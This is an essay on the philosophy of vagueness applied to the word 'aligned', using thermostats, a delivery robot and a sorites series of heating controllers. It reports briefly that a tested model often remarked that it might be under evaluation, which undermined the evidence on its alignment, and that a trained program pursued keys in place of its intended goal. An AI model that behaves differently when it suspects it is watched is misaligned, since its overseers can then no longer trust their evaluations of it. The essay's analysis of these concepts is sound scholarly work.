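# Borderline cases of an aligned AI system and the theories of vagueness

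## What "aligned" means and what a borderline case is

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do, or aim at, what people want. Researchers call a system "aligned" if this effort has succeeded and "misaligned" if it has failed. Both words apply most easily to a system that has goals, since one can then ask whether its goals are the right ones. But there is no agreed point at which a machine begins to have goals, and many existing systems are near it. A chess program, a robot vacuum cleaner and a chatbot all behave in some respects as if they had goals. Whether such systems are "aligned" is partly an engineering question and partly a question about the word. Philosophers of language have written extensively about words with no evident sharp boundary, under the heading of vagueness.

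### Goals or behaviour

As a working definition, a system is aligned if it is an agent and its goals are the ones its principals want it to have. It is misaligned if it is an agent and its goals are not the ones its principals want. "Principals" is an economics term for the people on whose behalf someone acts; for an AI system, they are the developers, owners or users it should serve. An agent is something that has goals and acts on them, though exactly what this requires is disputed.

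The definition requires both agency and goal match, which makes "misaligned" a stronger word than "not aligned". A stone is not aligned, because it has no goals, but it would be odd to call it misaligned. However, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports that the philosopher Leonard Dung counts every model that is not aligned as misaligned, which would include a model with no goals.

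Researchers on catastrophic risk often define alignment in terms of a system's goals. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) count a system as aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want, and as misaligned if its goals are not what the designers want them to be. They acknowledge that their arguments presuppose a system that pursues goals "in some sense". They think that even current systems can be said to have goals, but for readers who disagree, they stipulate that the future machines they discuss are goal-directed agents. This stipulation is harmless in a paper about machines that outdo humans at every kind of intellectual work, but it doesn't help with a machine that may not have goals at all.

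The rival approach defines alignment by behaviour, so a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, whatever goes on inside it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, starts from a common definition that covers goals, values and behaviour. It then concedes that scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have, so alignment research in practice deals only with behaviour. It therefore uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses a similar definition in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a thought experiment about superintelligent machines. Humans, he explains, would be aligned with ants if they did what the ants would want them to do, by the ants' own concepts.

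Cases on which the two approaches disagree are easy to find. A kettle that switches itself off when the water boils behaves exactly as its owner intends, and we can say so without deciding whether it has goals. Another system might behave well only under supervision. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) compares this with a society whose citizens behave well only while policemen are watching, and argues that robust alignment has to be a property of a system's internal organisation and not of its outputs. The paper uses "internal organisation" to mean the structure and interaction of components, which need not amount to goals, so its argument counts against the behavioural definition but does not quite establish the other one. The approaches can also disagree about an agent that wants the right thing but carries it out badly.

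Two 2026 papers show how far the field is from agreeing on what "aligned" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, point out that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word needs to say what has to be aligned and with what. They find three concepts in the machine-learning literature. On the first, an AI is aligned if it reliably does what its users or developers want. On the second, it is misaligned if its outputs, in the settings where people use it, create or worsen undesirable social trends. On the third, which comes from the literature on AI takeover, it is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world. Progress on one can be a setback on another. For example, researchers worried about misinformation will want models to make fewer false statements, but researchers worried about takeover may object to the same work because it makes the models more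 competent.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and denies that alignment is well defined. He argues in part that "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence someone expected, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless someone specifies which meaning applies in advance, almost any harmful result can later be called "unintended". He imagines an AI system that invents the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system might reasonably count as aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time, but if Transformers later did severe harm, someone judging by consequences could declare it misaligned. He also holds that human values conflict and shift too much to supply a single target. The point about hindsight seems right, but it is a reason to state which target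 one means and when one fixed it, as Großmann himself recommends. It does not show that the term "aligned" is useless once the target and date are stated.

### Ambiguity and vagueness

A word with several definitions is ambiguous, and choosing one of them removes the ambiguity but can leave the word vague. The *Vagueness* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with "child", which can mean someone's offspring or an immature person. A speaker can clear up the ambiguity by announcing that she means an immature person, but it will still be unclear whether some people are children in that sense. Another announcement would not settle those cases, because nobody can make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. Listeners would think she had introduced a special usage for a special purpose.

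The two also differ in how a speaker should respond to discovering them. Someone who says that all bachelors are men has no reason to take it back on learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal, but someone who says that a ferry is seaworthy does have a reason to be less sure on learning that it is a borderline case.

Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a customer-service model is aligned. One has read ten thousand test conversations, and in all of them the model did what the company intended. The other replies that nobody has shown what the model aims at, if it aims at anything. They may both be right, because the first is defining "aligned" by behavior and the second by goals. Suppose they agree to define it by goals. They should also agree on whose goals count, since *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that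 we can't answer whether a system is aligned until we specify for whom and by what standard. A model can suit the company that runs it and not the customers who talk to it. "Tall" also needs a standard, because a height that is tall for a jockey is short for a basketball player. Even by the standard for jockeys, though, some jockeys are borderline tall. Similarly, the engineers may agree on the definition, the standard and whose goals count, and still be unable to say whether this model has goals, and only the unclarity that remains at that stage is vagueness.

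### What a borderline case is

A borderline case of a word is one to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, because of the word itself and not only because data is missing. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, we can find out whether Mary has eleven siblings by counting them, but we might still not know whether she has many.

The classic vague word is "heap". One grain of sand is clearly not a heap and a million grains, suitably arranged, clearly are, but according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no precise answer to how many grains it takes. The word also produces a paradox. It seems obvious that removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, but anyone who accepts this and applies it often enough must conclude that a single grain is a heap. The paradox relies on the tolerance principle, the assumption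 that a very small change never affects whether a word applies.

An unclear case may be only a relative borderline case, which one method of inquiry leaves open but a better one might settle. An absolute borderline case is one that no possible method could settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She calculates his body mass index, which settles many cases but leaves some open, and then consults a weight-for-height chart, which leaves others open because it ignores bone size and the ratio of fat to muscle. The boy may be a relative borderline case at each stage without being an absolute one. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who gave the first official description of absolute borderline cases in a 1902 dictionary entry, attributed them to speakers, whose habits of language left the point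 undecided.

Much of the present uncertainty about AI systems is relative to the methods available for testing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that when Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output very often mentioned that this might be a test. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could give no reliable evidence of actual alignment. This is a serious problem, but better-disguised tests or better ways of reading the model's internal states might solve it. An evaluator's ignorance does not make a model a borderline case in the sense that matters for theories of vagueness.

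Suppose investigators know every parameter of a model and its output for every input. The model steers towards the same result in most settings, drifts from it in others, and stops steering towards it when someone rewords the request. More tests would only show more of the same pattern. If it is still unclear whether the pattern is a goal, the reason is that speakers have never needed to draw a line there. The Stanford entry gives reason to expect absolute borderline cases among unfamiliar things, for which nobody has needed to develop criteria, and machines with something like half a goal are very unfamiliar.

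People can also give up on a question too soon. Anatomists can find where a snake's tail begins by following the body down to the end of the rib cage, even though the question seems to have no answer. The philosopher Israel Scheffler took such examples as a warning never to declare an inquiry closed. Someone may yet discover a structure in neural networks that distinguishes the systems with goals, and then some apparently absolute borderline cases of "agent" would turn out to have been relative. So it is safer to describe an absolute borderline case as one that resists every inquiry than as one where there is no fact to find. This description is also compatible with one of the main theories of vagueness, which holds that there is a fact in such cases but we cannot know it.

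### How "aligned" could inherit the vagueness of "agent"

Published definitions of agency mostly leave room for borderline cases. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) defines an artificially intelligent agent as a computational system that perceives its environment, processes information and acts "sufficiently autonomously" to achieve goals with "a sufficient degree" of success. Baum does not say how much autonomy or success is enough. According to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), a system has agency "to the extent that" it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, and it adapts robustly to achieve coherent goals in a range of environments. Neither usefulness nor robustness has an obvious cut-off.

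*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) offers a sharper test, on which an agent is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program passes because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts items into classes and learns in the standard way does not pass, but it would if its makers artificially gave one class twice the weight of another. A language model that only reproduces the distribution of human text does not pass either, though further training on instructions and human feedback typically changes that. Taken strictly, the test seems to admit any program with even the slightest unintended tilt towards one outcome. Requiring a stronger preference would exclude such programs, but it would bring back borderline cases, because it is unclear how strong the preference has to be.

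Even if "agent" is vague, "aligned" may not be, because a phrase can be exact when one of its parts is vague. "Bald" is vague, but "bald and without a single hair" is true of exactly those people who have no hair. A man who is borderline bald has at least a few hairs, so the second half of the phrase excludes him. In general, "F and G" inherits the vagueness of F only if G does not clearly exclude every borderline case of F. If G clearly holds of such a case, the whole phrase is exactly as unclear as F. If G is unclear too, the result depends on how F and G are connected, and the theories of vagueness give different answers.

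"Aligned" inherits the vagueness of "agent" only if some borderline agents do not clearly fail the goal-match condition. Some do not, so "aligned" is vague if "agent" is. If the condition means "it has goals, and they are the wanted ones", it is unclear whether a borderline agent meets it, because it is unclear whether the agent has goals. If it means "whatever goals it has are the wanted ones", a borderline agent can easily meet it. An example is a delivery robot that heads for the address its owner enters, finds its way round most obstacles and gets stuck at the rest. It is debatable whether the robot has goals, but there is little doubt that if it has one, the goal is to bring the parcel where the owner wants it. One might object that a thing that only half has goals has nothing that could match anyone's wishes, and so clearly fails the condition. But this treats a borderline case of having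 goals as a clear case of lacking them.

The result is different when the goals don't match. Thorstad recounts an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues in which a program that had learned to open chests with keys was put in surroundings with plenty of keys, where it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Suppose that such a simple program is a borderline agent. It is still clearly not aligned, because either it is not an agent or it is an agent with the wrong goal. The goal-match condition has the same effect here as "without a single hair". It is unclear, however, whether the program is *mis*aligned.

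A second kind of borderline case arises when a system is clearly an agent but it is unclear whether its goals match. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) asks whether a robot's designers intended it to react in a certain way to an asteroid impact, and suggests that there may be no answer, since their intentions never covered asteroid impacts. Thorstad mentions a system that slightly overvalues situations in which humans drink green tea. If goals have to match perfectly, this system is misaligned, and so, probably, is every agent anyone will ever build. If a close match is enough, the definition should specify how close. Conitzer imagines a council of ant-aligned humans who have to decide whether the ants would want some ants to travel at nearly the speed of light. He doubts that there is a meaningful question about what ants would want in such matters.

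A real language model may well be unclear in both respects, so it is a poor first example. The implications of a theory of vagueness are easier to see when only one thing is unclear at a time.

### Four test sentences

Let the specimen be a borderline agent whose goals, so far as it has any, are the ones its principals want. The delivery robot will do. Four sentences about it separate the theories of vagueness from one another:

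1. It is aligned.
2. It is aligned or not aligned.
3. It is aligned or misaligned.
4. It is neither aligned nor misaligned.

If *A* stands for "it is an agent" and *M* for "its goals, so far as it has any, are the wanted ones", then "aligned" means *A* ∧ *M* (*A* and *M*) and "misaligned" means *A* ∧ ¬*M* (*A* and not *M*). For the specimen, *M* is clearly true, so "it is aligned" is exactly as true as *A*, and "it is misaligned" is clearly false. "It is aligned or misaligned" is therefore also exactly as true as *A*, and "it is neither aligned nor misaligned" is exactly as true as ¬*A*.

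Many people would naturally say that a borderline case is "neither aligned nor misaligned". Taken literally, this means that the robot, like the stone, is not an agent, rather than that its status is unclear. "It is aligned or misaligned" can sound like a truism, since it is one for every clear agent whose goals either match or do not, but it implies that the robot is an agent, which is in doubt. "It is aligned or not aligned" does not imply this. It is an instance of the law of excluded middle, the principle of classical logic that for any statement either it or its negation holds, and a theory on which it is not fully true has to explain why.

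Three theories of vagueness have been the most useful for understanding sentences like these. Degree theorists give a borderline statement a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Supervaluationists hold that a statement is true if it is true on every permissible way of making its vague words exact, and that a simple statement about a borderline case is neither true nor false. Epistemicists hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary and that vagueness is our ignorance of where it lies.

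The nearest precedent for applying these theories to AI is *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which sorts approaches in AI policy and governance by the view of vagueness that each resembles. Two of its three headings are epistemicism and semantic indeterminacy, the idea behind supervaluationism. But the paper is about vagueness in the specification of what a system is supposed to do. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how the three theories treat the word "aligned". What each theory implies about the delivery robot therefore has to be inferred from its general rules, and the theory's defenders have not endorsed these inferences.

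## The thermostat

A thermostat is about the simplest machine to which anyone has seriously attributed a goal. It compares a room's temperature with the setting on a dial and switches the heating on or off accordingly. We stipulated that the delivery robot was a borderline agent, but we can't do that for thermostats. A thermostat might be a clear non-agent, like the stone, or a genuine but very minimal agent, and philosophers and computer scientists have defended both views.

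### Beliefs for thermostats

The dispute goes back to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), a memo by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs or wants to a machine when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. His example was a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting and off when it is a degree above. He gave it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs or this goal to understand a thermostat. But thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, and the same beliefs and goal fit all of them.

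In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle quoted McCarthy's remark that thermostats "can be said to have beliefs" and rejected it, acknowledging that he gave no argument for doing so. In his view, the study of the mind starts from such facts as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and a theory that contradicts them is false. He thought people talk as if thermostats had beliefs because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we find it natural to describe them with words that literally apply only to us. He also argued that if a thermostat has beliefs in the same sense as we do, AI research cannot tell us what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

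Searle agreed with his critics that understanding comes in degrees. He said that he understood English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all. He even agreed that the law of excluded middle may not apply straightforwardly to some statements about understanding. But he held that there are also clear cases on either side, and that cars, adding machines and programmed computers clearly understand nothing at all. On his view the same is true of the thermostat, so the vagueness of mental words does not make it a borderline case.

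McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant to ascribe beliefs to all machinery. He thought we should ascribe them only where this is the best way to express what someone knows about a system, which is sometimes true of thermostats. For example, a parent can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to deal with collections of no things or one thing, but a number system should still include 0 and 1.

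The candle example shows less than McCarthy wanted. An electrician could tell the child, in about as few words, that the candle will heat the sensor and the sensor will switch off the furnace. Talk of belief helps the child but not the electrician, and it would be strange if whether the thermostat had beliefs depended on who was looking at it.

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) addresses this problem with the "intentional stance", a method of prediction. We treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity this way really is a believer, and there is nothing more to being one. He excluded the lectern in a lecture room, even though it behaves just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised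 world and wanted to stay there, because we already knew that it would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

An engineer doesn't need the intentional stance for a thermostat either, but Dennett kept the thermostat as an example, about the most degenerate case that could hold our attention. He argued that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that its success is an objective matter. Even Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics would be missing something if they didn't see that many other movements would have placed the same order. He also found "no magic moment" on the way from thermostats to people, and the small-step argument in the next section starts from this claim.

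If a goal is a pattern of this kind, the case for attributing one to thermostats in general is stronger than the case for attributing one to any single thermostat. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that we can justifiably speak of an animal's goals because it seeks food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and no single mechanism explains all of those actions and no others. A single thermostat warms the room in one way and in response to one stimulus, and its mechanism explains everything it does.

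### A test for agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer watches a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step, and compares two kinds of explanation for the outputs. A device explanation is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next output, given the inputs and outputs so far. An agent explanation starts from a goal and predicts that the system will usually return one of the outputs that best serve it.

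There are many possible rules and many possible goals, so the observer averages over them. Each rule gives some probability to the outputs that the system actually produced. Let *D* be the weighted average of these probabilities for all the rules, and *G* the corresponding average for all the goals. In the most general version of the test, each extra bit in the description of a rule or goal halves its weight, so simple explanations count for more. The observer begins by giving the two kinds of explanation a probability of 1/2 each. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

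P(agent | outputs) = *G* / (*D* + *G*)

For example, if the goals predict the outputs nine times as well as the rules do, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.9.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a simulated maze containing four coloured balloons. The device rules could depend only on what was directly in front of the triangle and on its last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 10¹⁴ different rules even without random errors. There were only four goals, one for each balloon.

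The test gave a probability of 1.00 that the triangle was a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps, and a probability of 1.00 that it was an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon. These figures are rounded; in the second case, the goals predicted the moves about 940 times as well as the rules did. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also a device, with probability 1.00. A rule for turning at walls is enough to explain its path, but the test could not have detected a goal of avoiding walls, because that was not one of the four goals it included.

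A hundred random moves gave a probability of 0.92 for a device, although both kinds of explanation predicted the moves worse than giving each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 every time. The test allows only these two explanations, so their probabilities must add up to 1. The device got the higher probability because the rules predicted the moves slightly less badly than the goals did.

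On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then changed direction and went to the green one. The triangle scored 1.00 as an agent if agents may switch goals on the way, but the device explanation fits much better if they have to keep the same goal throughout. The result therefore depends on what the observer counts as an agent.

Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat informally, without running their test on it, and put it "on the knife edge". We can describe it as a device that starts heating when the temperature is below the setting, or as an agent that keeps the temperature close to the setting. The two descriptions are about equally simple. They contrast it with the part of the Go program AlphaGo that selects moves without looking ahead. That network only reacts to the position on the board, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary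 numbers, while the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short.

### What a probability of one half means

If the two descriptions of the thermostat were equally good, *G* would equal *D* and the probability would be 0.5. That would not imply that the thermostat is half an agent, or that it is half true that it is an agent.

Before the observer has seen any outputs, the probability is 0.5 for everything, including stones and chess champions. As the observer watches, the probability moves towards 0 or 1 for most systems, even if the systems themselves do not change. A degree of agency would be a property of the system, so it would not depend on how long someone had been watching.

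A higher probability doesn't mean more agency either. One triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds that it was an agent were about 98,000 to 1, compared with 940 to 1 for the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so even an inefficient path that ends there is strong evidence of a goal. If these odds measured agency, the less efficient triangle would be more of an agent. There are other measures of how goal-directed a system is.

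Degrees of truth obey different rules from probabilities. The probability that a thing is an agent or not an agent is always 1. On the most common degree theory, an "or" statement is as true as the truer of its two halves, so if "it is an agent" is half true, "it is an agent or not an agent" is also only half true. A probability of one half also normally reflects a fact we don't know. Someone chatting online with either a person or a simple script may give each a probability of 0.5, but it is definitely one or the other, and finding out where the replies come from would settle which. With a thermostat, we can know how every part works and still not know whether to call it an agent.

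The 0.5 for the thermostat would therefore mean only that two descriptions are tied. Orseau and colleagues more or less accept this, since they call the probability subjective and take it to measure how much sense it makes to call something an agent. But the test treats the two descriptions as competing hypotheses when both are true. The thermostat starts heating when the temperature falls below the setting, and in doing so it keeps the temperature close to the setting. The tie is a reason to expect people to hesitate over the word "agent", which is some evidence that the thermostat is a borderline case, but the number adds nothing to that evidence.

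### Frames of reference and rival minimums

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame of reference. On the definition they start from, an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. The observer must decide how to apply each condition. For a thermostat, we can draw the boundary around the box on the wall or around the whole heating system. If any change of output counts as adaptation, the thermostat adapts every time it switches on, but if only a change in how it responds to temperature counts, it never adapts.

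The condition about goals causes the most trouble because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

"Arbitrary" seems too strong. Dennett's objection to the lectern applies equally to the broken thermostat, since anyone who knows that its output never changes learns nothing more from being told its goal. Discussions of AI safety sometimes go further than Dennett did. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, draws on his work to argue that whether a system is an agent is never an observer-independent fact. Dennett himself, however, thought it "intolerable" that something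 might be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one.

Depending on a frame is different from being vague, just as needing a standard is different from being vague in the case of "tall". A frame might settle the question about thermostats completely, or it might leave it open, particularly if the frame contains a word like "meaningful".

Other recent papers set different minimums for agency. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) require a system to act towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They exclude the thermostat because it does only the first. Yet they also say that agency is a spectrum, and they include the thermostat in a table of systems with varying degrees of it. A spectrum of agency can have a minimum, but then the thermostat shouldn't be on it.

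Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) set a stricter standard in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. An agent has to build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably choose the best. By that standard, a thermostat could at most be "agent-like" in a broad and metaphorical sense. They note, however, that Russell and Norvig's well-known AI textbook classes it as a "simple reflex agent", and they don't claim that there is only one correct concept of agency. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires five elements, each at least partly present, and treats agency above that minimum as a matter of degree. One of the five is an assessment of what matters in the present situation, which a thermostat presumably lacks, since nothing in it weighs one concern against another.

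Most of this disagreement is about which definition to use. The thermostat is clearly not an agent by Adlam and colleagues' definition and clearly is one by Russell and Norvig's, so it isn't a borderline case under either. It is at most a borderline case of the looser idea of an agent behind the working definition of "aligned". That idea requires only that an agent has goals and acts on them.

### Three thermostats

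Suppose one thermostat follows the dial as its owner wishes. A second is stuck and outputs "20 degrees" whatever the dial shows. In a third, someone has swapped two wires, so it turns the heating on when the room is warmer than the setting and off when it is colder. The working definition gives different results depending on whether thermostats are agents, so the table covers both possibilities.

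| | Working definition, if thermostats are not agents | Working definition, if a working thermostat is a minimal agent | Behavioural definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the dial | Neither aligned nor misaligned; working | Aligned | Aligned |
| Stuck at 20 degrees | Neither; broken | Still neither, because it no longer responds to anything | Aligned at most while the owner wants 20 degrees |
| Wired backwards | Neither; broken | Misaligned, or aligned with a false belief | Not aligned |

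The first thermostat is like the delivery robot, in that "it is aligned" is exactly as doubtful as "it is an agent". But the match between its goal and its owner's wishes is much less of an achievement. Dennett pointed out that the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. Its goal therefore depends on how people connect and set it. An owner who installs it properly and turns the dial has more or less guaranteed that its goal matches her wishes, so calling it aligned means little more than that it works.

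The stuck thermostat is broken. It responds to neither the room nor the dial, and attributing a goal to it would not improve our predictions. But the answer depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If the boiler has its own controls that hold the room at 20 degrees, we still have as much reason to attribute a goal to the whole heating system as to the first thermostat. That goal would be the wrong one whenever the owner wanted a different temperature. On the behavioural definition, the thermostat seems to be aligned until she turns the dial and not aligned afterwards, though nothing inside it has changed. We can avoid this by also considering what it would do at other settings, and a definition meant to help us decide whether to rely on a machine should probably include that.

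When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he wondered whether the thermostat there "believed" it was too cold, or whether the furnace thermostat "believed" the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to turn off the flow of hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. If we take this language seriously, each explanation involves a false belief or an inability to act, and none involves a bad goal. Even if the thermostats were agents, then, the trouble upstairs would not have been misalignment on the working definition.

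This makes the third thermostat a difficult case. Perhaps it correctly registers that the room is too warm and has the goal of making it warmer, or perhaps it has the right goal and mistakes a warm room for a cold one. With a person we could look for other evidence, because someone who wrongly believes that a room is cold will probably also put on a sweater. The thermostat does only one thing, and both explanations fit it equally well. Dennett held that when a person's beliefs contradict one another, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires the person has. If that is right for people, it is even more plausible for a miswired thermostat. So even if we grant that the thermostat is an agent, it may be unclear whether it is misaligned. It is clearly broken, though, because that depends only on what its makers designed it to do.

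The behavioural definition treats all these faults alike, and if we applied it to every artefact, a burnt-out light bulb would be misaligned. Its defenders can restrict it to AI systems, but then they need some other way to decide which machines count as AI systems. Researchers worry that misaligned agents may be very good at pursuing the wrong thing. The backwards thermostat is a little like that. If an open window in winter cools the room below the setting, it turns off the heating and makes the room colder still. But calling it misaligned won't help an electrician work out which wires to swap.

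## From thermostat to autonomous agent in small steps

Dennett claimed that there is no magic moment on the way from thermostats to people. If he is right, no single improvement turns a device into an agent, and it can seem to follow that no number of improvements will either. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) reports that Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, is usually credited with inventing it. To see how it works for "agent" and "aligned", we need an actual series of machines.

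### A row of heating controllers

Suppose that any of seven controllers could heat the same house.

| Controller | What it adds | What we can increase gradually to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain thermostat | Turns the heating on below the set temperature and off above it | |
| Thermostat with a schedule | Lowers the setting at night | The size of the reduction at night |
| Thermostat that learns habits | Moves the schedule towards the times when people turn the dial | How far each turn of the dial moves the schedule |
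| Predictive controller | Forecasts the building's temperature and starts heating in advance | The weight of the forecast |
| Trained controller | Finds its own heating rule by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for comfort and low bills) | How far training may move the rule from the programmed one |
| Planning assistant | Uses a language model to turn the owner's requests into plans for the heating, blinds and appliances, which she approves | The share of decisions that the plans settle |
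| Energy buyer | Plans and acts on its own initiative, and buys energy with the household's money | The amount it may spend without approval |

Each of these improvements is large, but we can divide it. Take the predictive controller. Let *T* be the temperature of the room, *S* the setting, and *D* the change in temperature that the controller forecasts for the next hour if the heating stays off. The controller turns the heating on whenever

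*T* + *kD* < *S*

where *k* is the weight of the forecast. If *k* is 0, the forecast has no effect and the machine behaves exactly like the thermostat that learns habits. If *k* is 1, it starts heating as soon as it expects the room to be too cold in an hour. Now raise *k* by a thousandth at a time. When the forecast is a drop of 2 degrees, each step moves the temperature at which heating starts by 0.002 degrees, and nobody in the house would notice. If someone still thinks that a thousandth matters, we can use a millionth.

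Dividing each of the six improvements into a thousand steps gives a row of 6,001 machines, from the plain thermostat (machine 1) to the energy buyer (machine 6,001). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the members of a sorites series must lie in order along a dimension that determines whether a word applies, and neighbours must differ only slightly. The word must also be true of the first member and false of the last.

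"Not an agent" seems to change from true to false along this row. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) observes that most people wouldn't want to call a thermostat a true agent, because it only reacts and has no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives. But the energy buyer seems to have goals and act on them, which is all the working definition requires.

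### Three forms of the argument

The simplest form of the argument is a chain of conditionals. Machine 1 is not an agent. If machine 1 is not an agent, then machine 2 is not an agent. If machine 2 is not an agent, then machine 3 is not an agent, and so on. After 6,000 such conditionals, we conclude that the energy buyer is not an agent. This uses only modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q".

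Mathematical induction replaces the 6,000 conditionals with one general premise, the induction step. If *A*(*n*) stands for "machine *n* is an agent" and ¬ for "not", the argument is:

- ¬*A*(1)
- For every *n*, if ¬*A*(*n*), then ¬*A*(*n*+1)
- Therefore, for every *n*, ¬*A*(*n*)

The line-drawing form does without the induction step. It assumes only that machine 1 is not an agent and that some machine in the row is. If so, there must be an agent with the lowest number. It isn't machine 1, so another machine comes just before it, and that machine is not an agent. Therefore:

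- For some *n*, ¬*A*(*n*) and *A*(*n*+1)

This means that there is a last non-agent in the series and that the next system is an agent, although the two may differ only by 0.002 degrees or by one euro in what the machine is allowed to spend. In the other two forms, the conclusion looks false, so we search for the mistake. In this form, the premises look true and the reasoning is valid in classical logic, so we have to accept the conclusion, explain why it is less strange than it sounds, or give up some classical logic.

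In an informal version of the argument, someone walks along the row and classifies the machines one at a time. At some point she has to stop saying "not an agent". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Diana Raffman suggested that the speaker then also becomes disposed to call the previous few machines agents, although she has just denied that they were. On this view, she never treats two neighbours differently at the same moment. Critics replied that this may explain why speakers find the induction step plausible, but that the original argument is about the machines, not about how anyone classifies them.

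All three forms can also run downwards. The energy buyer is an agent, and if any machine is an agent, so is the one just before it. Therefore the plain thermostat is an agent. We can't accept the argument in both directions, because every machine would then be both an agent and not an agent, but we might accept it in one. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a narrow account of agency, associated with Donald Davidson, on which action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and argues that no current AI system meets this standard. Anyone who holds the narrow account can therefore agree that the energy buyer is not an agent. On a rival, broad account, even a biological cell is an agent, and Longin argues that AI systems in general are too. Someone who holds that account might accept that the thermostat is an agent.

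Accepting the thermostat as an agent only moves the problem, however. We can extend the row below it by making the thermostat respond less and less to the room, until it is stuck at 20 degrees. Hardly anyone would say that a stuck thermostat has a goal. Someone who denies that the energy buyer is an agent faces the same argument if small steps lead from it to something she does count as an agent. In 1979 the philosopher Peter Unger took the more radical view that words like "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. If "agent" were such a word, there would be no agents, and nothing would be aligned or misaligned.

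The same argument applies to "aligned" if we suppose that any goals a machine has are the ones the household wants it to have. As with the delivery robot, "aligned" is then exactly as true of each machine as "agent". We can argue up the series from the thermostat, which is not aligned, to the conclusion that the energy buyer is not aligned, or down from the energy buyer, which is aligned, to the conclusion that the thermostat is aligned. The behavioural definition avoids this puzzle because it counts a thermostat that follows the dial as aligned.

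"Misaligned" needs a different row, because every machine in this one is clearly not misaligned. Suppose an energy supplier has designed all the machines to use more energy than the household wants. The thermostat keeps the house a degree warmer than the dial shows, and the energy buyer chooses expensive contracts that profit the supplier. No machine in this row is aligned, but if the thermostat is not an agent, it is not misaligned either. The upward argument then leads to the conclusion that the energy buyer isn't misaligned, which would mean that nobody could ever build a misaligned machine by adding one small feature at a time.

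### The price of denying the induction step

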